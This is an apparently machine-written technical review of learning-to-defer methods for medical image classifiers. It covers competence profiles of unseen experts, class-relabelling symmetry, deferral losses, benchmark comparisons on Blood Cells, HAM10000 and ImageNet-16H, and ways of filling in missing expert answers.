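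| 2 | heart failure | 0.6 | 0.33 | no disease | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | no disease | 0.1 | 0.67 | pneumonia | 0.3 | 0.83 |

A rejector that weights the accuracy in position 1 by 2 and ignores the other positions would score G at 1.67 before the change and 0.67 after it. The six numbers stay at 0.6, 0.3, 0.33, 0.017, 0.83 and 0.011, because the classifier's top class is still heart failure and G's best class is still pneumonia, wherever they appear in the list.

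Strong and colleagues' proof is equally short. If two situations produce the same six numbers, any function of those numbers gives both the same deferral score. The result holds for every network design and needs no assumption about training.

It also needs a rule for ties. If G had also recognised nine out of ten healthy chests, pneumonia and no disease would share the highest mean. Standard software breaks a tie by picking the lowest-numbered class, which is pneumonia before the renumbering and no disease after it, so the second number would change from 0.3 to 0.1 and the decision might change too. Developers could prevent this by picking the tied class to which the classifier gives the higher probability.

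A related difficulty arises when an expert's top two classes are nearly tied. If one more misread scan moves the expert's best class from pneumonia to no disease, the profile hardly changes, but the second number jumps. Strong and colleagues remark that similar profiles should lead to similar decisions because the network is a continuous function, which holds as long as the expert's best class stays the same.

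### What the six numbers leave out

The benefit of deferring comes from the expert's skill on classes other than the classifier's top class. The six numbers describe this skill for at most one such class, the expert's best class. If the expert's best class is also the classifier's top class, only three of the six numbers are distinct, and none describes the expert's skill on any other class.

Suppose radiologists T and U each read ten scans per class. Both recognise nine of the ten pneumonias. T recognises eight of the heart failures and seven of the healthy chests, while U recognises one of the heart failures and three of the healthy chests. For a scan with probabilities of 0.6 for pneumonia, 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for no disease, all six numbers are the same for both radiologists. But T's estimated chance of being right is 0.79 and U's is 0.58, compared with 0.6 for the system if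 it answers "pneumonia". The system should therefore defer to T, but answer "pneumonia" itself when U is on duty. A rejector that receives only the six numbers cannot do both.

This would hardly show up in the main simulations in the 2025 version of the paper, where each expert was perfect on one class and had the same accuracy $c$ on all the others. Such an expert is right with probability $p_{k_e}+(1-p_{k_e})\,c$. If the classifier's top class is not the expert's best class, $\mu_{k^*}$ estimates $c$, so the six numbers contain everything in this formula. If the two classes are the same, deferring can't lower expected accuracy, whatever $c$ is.

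Hiding the class names doesn't require discarding this much. The reference rule compares $\sum_k p_k\mu_k$ with the largest $p_k$. Neither quantity depends on the order of the classes, so the rule already has the required symmetry, and it still uses the expert's skill on every class. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* also allows summaries that ignore order, such as the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Developers could add $\sum_k p_k\mu_k$ as a seventh number so that the rejector could distinguish T from U.

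### Training without the experts' answers

Tailor and colleagues' loss needs an expert's answer to each training case. Strong and colleagues replace this answer with an estimate from the expert's profile:

$$-\log s_y\;-\;w_y\,\mathbb{I}[k_e=y]\,\log s_\perp,\qquad w_y=\max(0,\ \mu_y-\lambda\sigma_y).$$

The indicator rewards deferral only if the true class is the expert's best class. The weight $w_y$ is a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that subtracts $\lambda$ standard deviations from the mean, with $\lambda=1$ by default. An expert who recognised nine out of ten pneumonias gets a weight of 0.73, and one who recognised 90 out of 100 gets 0.86, so the loss rewards deferral less when the estimate rests on fewer cases. In each training step, the developer recomputes the profile from a random part of the context set so that the rejector learns how much such estimates vary.

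Strong and colleagues' method still needs true labels for the training cases, but experts only have to answer the cases in their context sets. The blood-cell dataset had 11,959 training images and four training experts, with 120 demonstrations per expert. Strong and colleagues' method therefore needs 480 expert answers, while Tailor and colleagues' method would need those plus another 47,836 if every expert answered every training image.

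The hundredfold saving is a best case. Tailor and colleagues' loss allows different experts to answer different images, so one answer per image would be enough to use the whole training set. That would take 11,959 answers, about 25 times the 480. The result might be worse because each expert would contribute only about 3,000 answers, though that is still far more than 120.

### A loss that rewards only the expert's best class

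The loss above comes from the 2025 version of the paper, and a published summary of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* gives the same form. Its minimum follows from the same calculation as for the population loss. Averaged over the possible labels of one case, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_k p_k\log s_k\;-\;w\,p_{k_e}\log s_\perp,$$

where $w$ is the weight for the expert's best class. The best shares are

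$$s_k=\frac{p_k}{1+w\,p_{k_e}},\qquad s_\perp=\frac{w\,p_{k_e}}{1+w\,p_{k_e}}.$$

The class shares are in the right proportions, so the classifier remains optimal. The deferral share is always lower than the top class share, because $w$ is below one for any finite number of demonstrations and $p_{k_e}$ can't exceed the highest class probability. A system that fitted this loss perfectly, with calibrated probabilities, would therefore never defer under the usual rule, which requires the deferral score to be at least as high as every class score.

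For the scan with a 0.6 probability of pneumonia, G's estimated chance of being right is 0.67, so the system should defer. With the population loss, the shares would be 0.40 for deferral and 0.36 for pneumonia. With Strong and colleagues' loss, the shares are 0.30 and 0.42, so the system keeps the scan.

This derivation describes only the ideal minimum. When the expert's best class is also the classifier's top class, the gap between the two scores can be small, and fitting errors could then push the deferral score above the class score. The summary reports that leaving out the confidence bound led to over-deferral, so trained systems may well depart from the ideal.

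For their main measure, Strong and colleagues rank cases for deferral by the difference between the deferral score and the highest class score, then average system accuracy over all deferral budgets, so the measure does not depend on the usual rule. A hospital could do something similar by choosing a threshold that matches its deferral budget. But the threshold only determines how many of the ranked cases are deferred, and the ranking itself has problems.

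At the minimum, the system ranks cases by $w\,p_{k_e}/p_{k^*}$, the deferral share divided by the top class share. The expert's accuracy on the classifier's top class, $\mu_{k^*}$, doesn't appear in this ratio unless that class is also the expert's best. For three scans with G on duty, the results are:

| Pneumonia | Heart failure | No disease | Ratio | Expected gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
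| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.73 | −13.8 points |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.73 | +6.7 points |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.66 | +7.5 points |

Every scan that the classifier calls pneumonia has the same ratio, however confident the classifier is. A threshold of 0.70 would send G the near-certain pneumonia, which the classifier handles much better than G does, and withhold the scan on which G would help most. Deferring the near-certain pneumonia to a perfect specialist would waste the specialist's time but not lower accuracy. Deferring it to G would also lower accuracy, because G misses some pneumonias.

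When several experts are available, the method sends the case to the one with the highest deferral score. Suppose G has a colleague who recognised all ten heart failures and eight out of ten scans in each of the other classes. On the middle scan in the table, the colleague's estimated chance of being right is 0.80, against 0.67 for G. But the ideal ratio is 0.42 for the colleague and 0.73 for G, so the system picks G.

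A small change to the loss would remove these problems without more answers from experts. If the deferral term were weighted by $\mu_y$ for every class, not only the expert's best one, its average over the possible labels would be $\sum_k p_k\mu_k$. The usual comparison of scores would then reproduce the reference rule. The rejector would need this sum as an input, because the six numbers don't determine it. Cautious developers could use the lower confidence bound for every class. For G and the middle scan, this would give 0.55 instead of 0.67, and the system would keep the scan.

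### Where the symmetry stops

The proof shows that the best rule doesn't depend on class names. The rule can still treat pneumonias and fractures differently because it can depend on the scan, which looks the same whatever number the hospital gives to pneumonia. The six-number rejector is more restricted than the proof requires, because it doesn't take the scan as input and so can't distinguish a pneumonia from a fracture. This lowers accuracy if some classes are harder for experts than their profiles suggest.

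Suppose a radiologist recognises 90% of cases in every class overall. Doubtful chest scans are as hard for the radiologist as for the classifier, and the radiologist gets only 60% of them right. Doubtful wrist scans mostly confuse the classifier, and the radiologist gets 90% right. If the classifier is 65% confident on one scan of each type, the system should keep the chest scan and defer the wrist scan, but the six numbers can be identical for both. If all radiologists share this pattern, a rejector that knew the type of scan could learn the pattern during training and apply it correctly to most newcomers. Hiding the class names protects against errors with experts who have unusual strengths, but it discards information that is useful for ordinary ones. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* argues that in medical imaging, experts differ mainly in which classes they are good at.

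Unequal costs create another asymmetry. Suppose missing a pneumonia costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and compare two situations in which the classifier is 90% confident in its answer:

| Classifier's answer | Expert's accuracy on that class | Expert's accuracy on the other class | Expected cost of keeping | Expected cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no disease | 95% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.15 |
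| pneumonia | 95% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.46 |

When the profiles are equally certain, the six numbers are the same in both rows, but the hospital should defer only the scan that the classifier calls healthy. Calling that scan pneumonia to be safe would still cost 0.90. Renaming the classes leaves the best decision unchanged only if each cost moves with its class name. Developers could restore the symmetry by giving the rejector the expected costs of keeping and deferring, which don't depend on the order of the classes either.

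The symmetry also helps little when an expert's skills differ from a training expert's by more than the order of the classes. Renaming classes can turn a training expert into one who is perfect on class 5 and weak elsewhere, but not into one who is right 80% of the time on two classes and 50% on the rest. For the second kind of expert, the rejector has to generalise to combinations of the six accuracy numbers that may not have occurred in training. According to the published summary, partial remappings remain an open problem, as do shifts in which the expert's strengths and the classifier's probabilities don't move together.

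A visiting radiologist who uses a different grading scale is an example of a partial change. If the visitor's "grade 2" is the hospital's "grade 3" and vice versa, the profile will show no skill on either grade, even if the visitor recognises both perfectly. Renaming only the visitor's answers would fix the problem, but a profile that records only right and wrong answers doesn't contain the information needed to detect the swap.

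### Shuffling the class labels during training

Developers could also keep a full encoder and train it not to rely on class numbers. The summary of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* lists random relabelling during training as a direction for future work. Before each training step, developers would draw a random renumbering of the classes and apply it to the true labels, the expert's answers and the classifier's outputs. An expert who is strong on class 3 would then appear strong on class 5 in some steps and on class 1 in others, so every position in the input would receive the same training on average.

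This would keep the expert's skill on every class in the input, including the classifier's second choice. But the symmetry would be only approximate. Three classes can be numbered in 6 ways, seven in 5,040 and eleven in about 40 million, so training on a larger task would cover only a small fraction of the numberings. Averaging the deferral score over all numberings would make the symmetry exact, but would be impractical with many classes. The summary also mentions penalising the network when its output depends too much on particular positions, and using encoders that have the symmetry built in.

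Shuffling would also not stop Tailor and colleagues' encoder from recognizing classes, because the encoder receives image features along with the labels, and pneumonia looks the same when its class number changes. The network could learn to defer when the expert was right on images that look like the training experts' specialities, and would then fail on a new speciality for much the same reason as before. Developers could prevent this by removing the image features from the expert representation, but the encoder could then no longer detect differences in skill within a class.

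## Tests on experts unlike those in training

If the symmetry argument is right, a learned encoder should lose accuracy when a new expert is strong on a class where no training expert was, and the rejector that receives only six numbers should lose much less. To test this, researchers need experts whose answers were not used in training and whose strengths differ from the training experts' in a known way. Such experts are hard to find in hospitals, so most researchers simulate them.

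### Holding out a speciality

Strong and colleagues simulated specialists much as Tailor and colleagues had done in 2024. Every specialist was perfect on one class and had the same overlap probability $p$ on all the others. They split the specialists into two groups with different strong classes. They tested a system on the group it had trained with to measure accuracy with seen experts, and on the other group to measure accuracy with unseen experts.

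This design doesn't test a new expert with a familiar speciality, which is the case Tailor and colleagues had in mind. The omission hardly matters with these simulated experts, because a fresh context set from a seen expert looks just like one from a new expert with the same speciality. It would matter with real people, since no two have quite the same strengths.

The 2026 version uses more realistic simulations, in which an expert's chance of being right also depends on the individual image. According to a published summary of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, some of these experts are "variable" specialists, whose accuracy differs drastically from class to class, and others are "stable" specialists, whose accuracy is more even. The variable specialists are the more demanding test because it matters more which one is available.

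### One score for all deferral budgets

Researchers don't know what budget a hospital will set, so both versions of the paper average over all of them. Let $S(b)$ be system accuracy when the system defers a share $b$ of the cases, starting with those it most prefers to defer. The main score is the area under this curve:

$$\bar S=\int_0^1 S(b)\,db.$$

At $b=0$ the classifier answers everything, and at $b=1$ the experts do. A system that deferred cases at random would follow a straight line between these two accuracies and score halfway between them. A second score averages the experts' accuracy on deferred cases in the same way.

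The main score measures accuracy when the whole deferral budget is used. $S(0.8)$ is the accuracy after deferring exactly 80% of cases, but a hospital with a budget of 80% may defer fewer if the classifier is better.

With weak experts, this makes a large difference. The Blood Cells task has eight classes. At $p=0.2$, a specialist is right on 30% of cases outside the strong class and, if all classes are equally common, on 39% overall. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time and the system can choose among four specialists with different strong classes. The scores would then be roughly:

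| Way of deferring | Score |
|---|---|
| Random cases to random specialists | 64% |
| The classifier's mistakes first, to random specialists | 69% |
| The best cases first, each to the best specialist | 89% |

The last row assumes a system that knows in advance which of the classifier's answers are wrong. At a budget of 10%, this system would be right on 96.5% of cases, yet it scores less than the 90% a hospital would get by never deferring. The score is therefore useful for comparing how well two systems rank cases and choose specialists, but a poor measure of how much a hospital would gain.

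Averaging over budgets can also hide where two systems differ. They could be equally accurate at every budget up to 20%, which may be the highest a hospital can use, and still have scores 18 points apart because they differ by an average of 22.5 points at higher budgets.

### Where "up to 28%" comes from

In their abstract, Strong and colleagues report that with highly diverse experts, their method beat the next best by 1–16% when the experts were seen in training and by 4–28% when they were unseen. The 28% matches their Blood Cells result at $p=0.2$ with specialists from the other group, where their method scored 0.83 and Tailor and colleagues' scored 0.65. The difference of 18 percentage points is 28% of 0.65.

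The rival's score is about what random deferral would achieve. If the classifier's accuracy is between 85% and 95%, deferring at random to random specialists scores between 62% and 67%. This fits the diagnosis that the encoder fails on new specialities. It seems to have learned almost nothing that helped it use these specialists.

Most of the 18 points probably come from matching cases to the right specialist. With only one specialist on duty, even a perfect classifier and a perfect ranking of cases could not score much above 73%, because at high budgets the system must send most cases to someone who is right 30% of the time. To reach 83%, the system must have chosen among several specialists.

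That skill helps a hospital with a panel of readers, but a hospital with one radiologist on call can't choose between readers. With one specialist at a time and a classifier that is right 90% of the time, random deferral would score 64% and a perfect ranking 72%. No method could then have led another by 18 points unless the other did worse than random deferral.

The profile method also outperformed the other method by up to 16% with experts that both had seen in training. An inability to generalise to new strengths cannot explain this gap, so part of the profile method's advantage must have another source.

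### Variable and stable specialists

The 2026 comparison used three medical datasets: HAM10000 (skin lesions), Blood Cells and Liver Tumours. It included Tailor and colleagues' encoder with and without attention, the mechanism that gives more weight to demonstrations resembling the current case. The summary of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* gives these scores for variable specialists:

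| Dataset | Specialists | Six-number method | Plain encoder | Encoder with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | inside the population | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| HAM10000 | outside the population | 77% | 73% | 73% |
| Blood Cells | inside the population | 81% | 77% | 78% |
| Blood Cells | outside the population | 80% | 74% | 74% |

The six-number method leads in every row. As expected from the symmetry argument, its lead over the better encoder grows when the specialists come from outside the population, from 2 to 4 points on HAM10000 and from 3 to 6 on Blood Cells. But half of that larger lead is already present for specialists from inside the population, which again suggests an advantage unrelated to new strengths. One possible reason is that counting right answers describes an expert less noisily than a learned embedding does, especially with a small context set.

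The leads are also much smaller than 18 points. With experts from outside the training population, the lead on Blood Cells is 6 points, or 8% of the encoder's score, compared with 28% in 2025. The encoders lose 3 to 5 points when the specialists change, and they no longer score as if they were deferring at random. Their near-total failure in 2025 may therefore have depended on specialists who were perfect on one class and very inaccurate on the rest.

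With stable specialists, all the methods perform about equally well. A results listing for *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* gives the six-number method's best scores as 86% on HAM10000 and 89% on Blood Cells, both inside and outside the population. These scores must be for stable specialists, because the scores for variable ones are lower. Changing the stable specialists' speciality made no visible difference to the method's performance. On Liver Tumours, its best score was 88% inside the population.

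The summary treats the experts inside the population as newcomers, but they may have been the training experts. The listings for real annotators, described below, include the multi-expert design of Verma and colleagues only among the results inside the population, and that design has no output for a newcomer. If "inside the population" meant the training experts, as it did in 2025, nobody has cleanly compared the two approaches on a new person with familiar strengths. Tailor and colleagues' own test isn't a clean comparison either, since it mixed familiar and new experts and came before competence profiles. The omission would be serious, because a new colleague who trained at the same hospital as everyone else is probably the most common kind of newcomer.

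### Answers from real people

ImageNet-16H contains photographs from 16 categories that its creators distorted with different amounts of noise, along with the answers of real people. The six-number method and its rivals used these answers in place of simulated ones. A website that collects benchmark results gives the scores in two listings, Wizwand's *Learning to Defer on ImageNet-16H ID* for annotators inside the training population and Wizwand's *Learning to Defer on ImageNet 16H OOD* for those outside it. A higher noise level means a more distorted picture:

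| Noise level | Annotators | Six-number method | Plain encoder | Encoder with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | inside | 76% | 75% | 72% |
| 95 | outside | 76% | 74% | 73% |
| 110 | inside | 72% | 69% | 68% |
| 110 | outside | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| 125 | inside | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| 125 | outside | 66% | 63% | 61% |

The six-number method consistently leads both encoders, by 1 to 5 points in all six rows. The smallest leads could still be due to chance, because the listings round to whole points and give no margins of error.

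However, the encoders do about as well with annotators from outside the population. The plain encoder's average goes from 68.7% to 68.3%, and the version with attention improves from 66.3% to 67.0%. The six-number method improves from 70.7% to 71.0%. Its lead over the plain encoder grows by less than a point, while its lead over the version with attention shrinks slightly. With real people, the six-number method is somewhat better throughout, but the encoders show little of the failure on unfamiliar experts that motivated it.

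Annotators differ in general skill as well as in their pattern of strengths, which may mask some of the effect. At noise level 125, the six-number method's experts were right on 74% of deferred cases outside the population and 69% inside it, so the annotators outside may have been more skilled overall. People may also not specialise much in recognising everyday objects. If nearly everyone confuses the same animals, few annotators are strong where all the training annotators were weak. Radiologists who have spent years on one part of the body may differ more, so a weak effect on photographs doesn't rule out a strong one in a hospital.

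The two published scores also suggest where the six-number method gets its lead. Suppose the experts' accuracy on deferred cases, $D$, and the classifier's accuracy on kept cases, $C$, stayed the same at every budget. The main score would then be $(C+D)/2$, so $C=2\bar S-D$. Real accuracies do change with the budget, so this is only an approximation. For annotators inside the population, averaged over the three noise levels, it gives:

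| Method | Main score | Experts on deferred cases | Implied accuracy on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-number method | 70.7% | 82.0% | 59% |
| Plain encoder | 68.7% | 79.7% | 58% |
| Encoder with attention | 66.3% | 78.3% | 54% |
| Multi-expert design | 60.7% | 77.7% | 44% |

The multi-expert design trails the six-number method by ten points at every noise level, although developers train it directly on each expert's answers. By this estimate, nearly eight of the ten points come from the cases the classifier kept, and about two from the experts' accuracy. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) reports a likely reason, which is that classifier accuracy falls in existing multi-expert methods as the number of experts rises, both on simulated experts and on two datasets with real ones. The gap may therefore come more from a badly trained classifier than from poor knowledge of the experts.

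More than half of the lead over the encoder with attention comes from kept cases too. A system can do well on these because it has a better classifier or because it defers the harder cases. To tell which, one would have to give every method the same trained classifier and compare only how they defer.

The estimate also shows that the classifiers were weak on these distorted photographs and the people were much better. With such a large gap, knowing who is on duty rarely changes whether to defer, although it still helps in choosing among several people. A classifier closer to human accuracy would make these photographs a more informative test of the deferral rule.

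### Corrupted images

The 2026 version also tests deferral on corrupted images. The summary of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* reports that the six-number method outperformed competing methods at every level of corruption, with experts from inside and outside the population, but gives no figures for the margin.

Distorting the demonstrations' images changes the expert representation that Tailor and colleagues' encoder computes, even if the expert's record is the same, but it doesn't change the counts in a competence profile. Corruption still affects the classifier's probabilities, and therefore two of the six numbers the rejector receives. If it changes the classifier's top class, the rejector also receives the expert's mean and variance for a different class.

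This is an advantage only if the expert is as accurate on poor images as on good ones, and people usually aren't. In the six-number method's tests on ImageNet-16H, annotators outside the population were right on 91% of deferred cases at noise level 95, 82% at 110 and 74% at 125. Suppose a radiologist recognises 85% of pneumonias on sharp scans and 60% on blurred ones, and the classifier is right on 70% of the blurred ones. If the system's profile of the radiologist came from sharp scans and stayed the same, the system would keep deferring the blurred ones and lose ten points of accuracy on them.

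A hospital could avoid this by keeping separate counts for sharp and blurred scans. A corruption test would be convincing only if its experts had read the corrupted images.

### Does the simulator favour the rival?

The same researchers proposed the method and built the simulated experts, which could bias the comparison in the method's favor. They argue that the comparison, if anything, understates the method's lead, because an encoder with attention can in principle use the variation from image to image in the 2026 simulations, while a profile cannot.

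The scores in their own tables weaken this reply. If the variation within classes helped attention, the encoder with attention should beat the plain encoder. With variable specialists, the two are level in three of the four comparisons and one point apart in the fourth. The simulator may produce variation that attention could exploit, but the encoder with attention doesn't exploit it, perhaps because the context sets are too small to show which images an expert finds hard. With the real annotators, the encoder with attention did worse than the plain encoder in all six comparisons.

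Results from another group fit this pattern. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, system accuracy on a dataset of clothing images was 93.2% with the plain encoder and 93.1% with the attention version. On CIFAR-10, the experts' accuracy on deferred cases was 89.6% without attention and 89.2% with it.

The reply also concerns only differences within a class, while the shift under test is between classes. In 2025, the new experts were copies of the training experts with the strong class changed, which the six-number rejector is built to handle. Success on this test confirms that the design works as intended, but it gives little evidence of how the rejector would handle experts who differ in other ways, such as those with two strong classes instead of one or moderate accuracy on every class.

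A harder test would include pairs of experts with the same six numbers, such as radiologists T and U, who differed only on classes other than the classifier's first choice. A simulated population with many such pairs would favour an encoder that receives the expert's whole record, so the case for the six-number method would be much stronger if it still performed better.

### Who else has run the comparison

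*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* is the third version of the 2025 paper, by the same five researchers, so the two papers do not count as separate confirmations. No other group appears to have published a comparison of encoders and competence profiles on experts outside the training population.

The closest papers test something else. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* reruns Tailor and colleagues' methods, but not the profile method. The results listing for *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* also includes scores of 64.0% to 73.5% on three CIFAR-100 tests called "rapid fatigue," "normal fatigue" and "sustained high performance." Judging by their names, these tests vary how quickly an expert tires rather than which classes the expert is good at.

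Several public datasets record who gave each answer. *When More Experts Hurt* uses two of these, MiceBone and Chaoyang, to study deferral to a fixed list of real experts. CIFAR-10H, which holds people's answers to the CIFAR-10 test images, has many identified annotators but only about 200 answers from each. A context set with 15 demonstrations for each of the ten classes would use 150 of these. If two deferral rules gave different outcomes on a tenth of the remaining 50 images, the measured difference between them would have a standard error of about 4.5 points for each person. Researchers would have to average over many people to detect a lead of two or three points.

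The order of the answers also matters. Mou and colleagues found nine CIFAR-10H annotators who passed the dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions. If the context set came from the first half and the test from the second, these annotators' fatigue would look like unfamiliar strengths. Drawing both from the whole session would remove this problem but make the test easier than real use, where the demonstrations always come first.

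### What a test across hospitals would need

A convincing test would use radiologists from several hospitals. It would exclude from training some of the readers at the training hospitals and all of the readers at the other hospitals. The first group would show how well a method handles a new reader at a familiar hospital, and the second how well it handles readers from an unfamiliar one. Reporting the two results separately would fill a gap in the comparisons so far.

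The visitors would have to read some of the same scans as the home radiologists. If readers at hospital Y read only hospital Y's scans, a loss of accuracy there could come from its scanners or patients. With shared scans, the classifier's answers stay the same and only the reader changes.

The true labels should come from biopsies or follow-up where possible. If the home radiologists voted on the labels instead, a visitor trained to read borderline cases differently would appear less accurate than they are, and every method would learn not to defer to that visitor.

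Testing more readers would help more than collecting more scans from each. Suppose one method's lead over another varies between readers with a standard deviation of five points, and the two methods give different outcomes on a tenth of the scans. With 10,000 test readings in total, the precision would be:

| Readers | Test scans per reader | Standard error of the average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 2.5 points |
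| 10 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 25 | 400 | 1.0 point |

A true lead of three points would be hard to distinguish from zero with four readers but clear with 25. Each reader would also have to supply a context set. At 15 demonstrations for each of seven classes, that adds 105 scans per reader, or about 2,600 for 25 readers.

All methods should use the same classifier, and the comparison should include the average-expert rule and the reference rule. The reference rule defers whenever the expert's chance of being right, as estimated from the competence profile, is at least as high as the classifier's confidence. If it did as well as the six-number method, hospitals could do without a trained rejector. Researchers should also report accuracy with each reader on duty alone, at deferral budgets a hospital might set, such as 10% and 20%. They should let each system defer less than its budget allows.

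## Training with few expert labels, or with no trained deferral rule

A radiologist takes about an hour to read 105 old scans for a context set. Training a deferral rule can take far more of the experts' time, because the population loss of Tailor and colleagues uses experts' answers on the training cases. They trained on 10,000 Traffic Signs images and used all ten simulated experts throughout. If every expert answers every image, training uses 100,000 answers, while ten context sets of 100 demonstrations contain 1,000. At half a minute per scan, each of ten radiologists would spend 83 hours reading a training set of 10,000 scans and 50 minutes reading a context set of 100.

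Developers can reduce the number of expert labels they need in several ways. The population loss lets different experts answer different cases, so one reader per case would reduce the total to 10,000. Strong and colleagues' loss uses only the context sets. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) keeps a fixed list of experts but chooses which to ask about each training case. If the rules under consideration include a perfect one, the expected number of questions grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases. Four times as many cases then require about twice as many questions, instead of the four times as many required to ask every expert about every case.

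In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Montreuil, Dang and colleagues describe a system that learns during use, from the outcome of whichever decision it made, so it needs no answers collected in advance. Their general bound on its total extra loss over $T$ cases, compared with the best fixed rule, grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. The bound per case therefore shrinks, but halving it takes eight times as many cases, and in a hospital the early mistakes would affect patients. Neither of these two methods learns anything about a radiologist it has never consulted.

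### Filling in the missing answers

Another option is to predict the missing expert answers. *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on a few of one expert's answers and used it to generate artificial answers for the remaining training cases. In tests on simulated experts and on the recorded answers of real radiologists, a small number of answers per class was enough for the combined system to outperform both the machine and the human working alone. But each expert needs a separate model, so adding a new expert means training another one.

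Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, replace these with a single model for the whole population. They start from cases that all have true labels, and proceed as follows:

1. Train an image network on the true labels, then freeze it.
2. Collect a few answers from each of ten experts, spread evenly over the classes. The experiments used between 2 and 250 per class, or 20 to 2,500 per expert on a ten-class task.
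3. Train a predictor that receives a context set from one expert and a new image, and estimates the chance that this expert would classify the image correctly.
4. Use the predictor to fill in every expert's answer to every training case.
5. Train the deferral system on these synthetic answers with Tailor and colleagues' population loss.

The predictor in step 3 summarises the context set with the attention encoder described earlier. It learns from the collected answers by comparing its estimates with whether the expert was right. It also learns from images that no expert has answered, using a technique called FixMatch. The developer distorts such an image slightly and runs the predictor on it. If the predictor is at least 95% confident that the expert would be right, or at least 95% confident that the expert would be wrong, the developer treats that prediction as correct, distorts the same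 image heavily, and trains the predictor to give the same prediction again. For example, if the predictor is 97% confident that an expert would recognise a slightly distorted photograph of a cat, the developer trains it to predict the same for a heavily distorted version. If it were only 80% confident, the image would not be used in that training step.

Step 4 turns the predictions into synthetic answers. If the predictor assigns a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one, the synthetic answer is the true label. Otherwise, it is a wrong class picked at random. The choice of wrong class doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on whether the expert was right.

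An unseen expert provides 50 demonstrations, which the frozen encoder summarises without changing any weights. The reduction in labels therefore applies only to the training experts. In the setting with the fewest labels, a new expert has to answer 50 cases, compared with 20 for each training expert.

### How well synthetic answers worked

Ramgolam and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, Traffic Signs and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes. Their simulated experts were always right on eight classes out of ten, or 34 out of 43 for Traffic Signs. They deliberately used a small classifier, because a strong one would have left the experts little to do. With 100 answers per expert on the ten-class tasks and 86 on Traffic Signs, system accuracy was:

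| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90.4% | 76.3% | 74.8% |
| Expert alone | 82.0% | 82.0% | 86.9% |
| Average-expert system | 91.8% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.5% | 85.8% | 91.6% |
| Plain encoder | 93.2% | 89.1% | 92.9% |

Most of the improvement over the classifier comes from having an expert at all. Adapting to the individual expert with the plain encoder adds 1.4 to 3.3 points to the average-expert system.

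For comparison, they trained the same systems on the experts' complete answers. On CIFAR-10, that takes ten answers to each of 45,000 training images, or 450,000 in all, compared with 1,000 for the system in the table. They report that 50 answers per expert closed most of the gap in accuracy. The comparison is in charts, so the remaining gap is hard to measure exactly. On Traffic Signs, however, the attention version's experts were right on 95.0% of deferred cases, the same as with complete answers.

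This is a large saving, but the simulated experts made it easy. According to the paper, an expert always answers wrongly outside the strong classes, but the reported 82.0% fits an expert who guesses among all ten classes there and is occasionally right. Either way, a simple table would do nearly as well as the predictor. Developers could use two answers per class to note which classes an expert gets right, then fill in the rest using the true labels. If the experts guess, about 98% of the entries would be correct. Such a table would be unreliable for a real radiologist. One who recognises 80% of pneumonias would get both demonstrations right 64% of the time, only one right 32% of the time and neither right 4% of the time.

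The unseen experts were also very similar to the seen ones. Five of the ten experts in the evaluation were unseen, and any two experts who are strong on eight classes out of ten share at least six strong classes. Ramgolam and colleagues write that the results hold for both seen and unseen experts, but their figures combine the two groups.

Weaker experts exposed a more serious problem. On CIFAR-10, the change in system accuracy relative to the classifier alone was:

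| | Two strong classes per expert | Five strong classes | Eight strong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-expert system | −11.8 | −3.8 | +9.3 |
| Fine-tuning | −12.3 | −4.1 | +9.4 |
| Plain encoder | −0.9 | +4.4 | +12.9 |
| Encoder with attention | −3.6 | +4.9 | +12.7 |

A system that never deferred would score zero, so the negative entries mean that adding the expert did harm. Experts with two strong classes are right on less than 30% of images, so the average-expert system should have left everything to the classifier. It may have deferred too often, or joint training may have made the classifier worse. The paper gives no figures for weak experts with complete answers, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the synthetic answers. A hospital should compare the finished system with its classifier alone before using it.

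### From a wrong synthetic answer to a wrong decision

The deferral system learns about the experts' skill on the training cases only through the synthetic answers, so it treats their errors as facts about the experts. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the share of an expert's right answers that the synthetic data record as wrong, and $\epsilon_0$ the share of wrong answers that they record as right. For cases like $x$, the expert then appears to have the accuracy

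$$\tilde a=(1-\epsilon_1)\,a+\epsilon_0\,(1-a).$$

A system that minimises the population loss on these data defers when $\tilde a\geq q$ instead of when $a\geq q$. If both error rates are 10%, an expert who is right 90% of the time appears to be right 82% of the time, and one who is right 30% of the time appears to be right 34% of the time. Such errors make strong experts look weaker and weak experts look stronger. If the classifier is 85% confident, the system keeps a case it should defer to the stronger expert, and loses five points of expected accuracy on that case.

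A decision changes only when the classifier's confidence lies between an expert's true accuracy and their apparent accuracy. The loss on a case therefore cannot exceed the difference between the two, which is eight points for the stronger expert. More training images do not reduce this difference, because the predictor makes the same errors when it fills in the experts' answers for them.

Rounding in step 4 can produce a much larger distance. Suppose a radiologist recognises 70% of the cases of every condition, and nothing in the scans indicates which ones. A well-fitted predictor gives a 0.70 chance of a right answer for every scan, and step 4 rounds each of these up to a right answer, so the radiologist appears perfect. The system then defers even when the classifier is 90% confident, and loses 20 points of accuracy on those scans. This problem could not show up with the simulated experts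 because they were nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given class.

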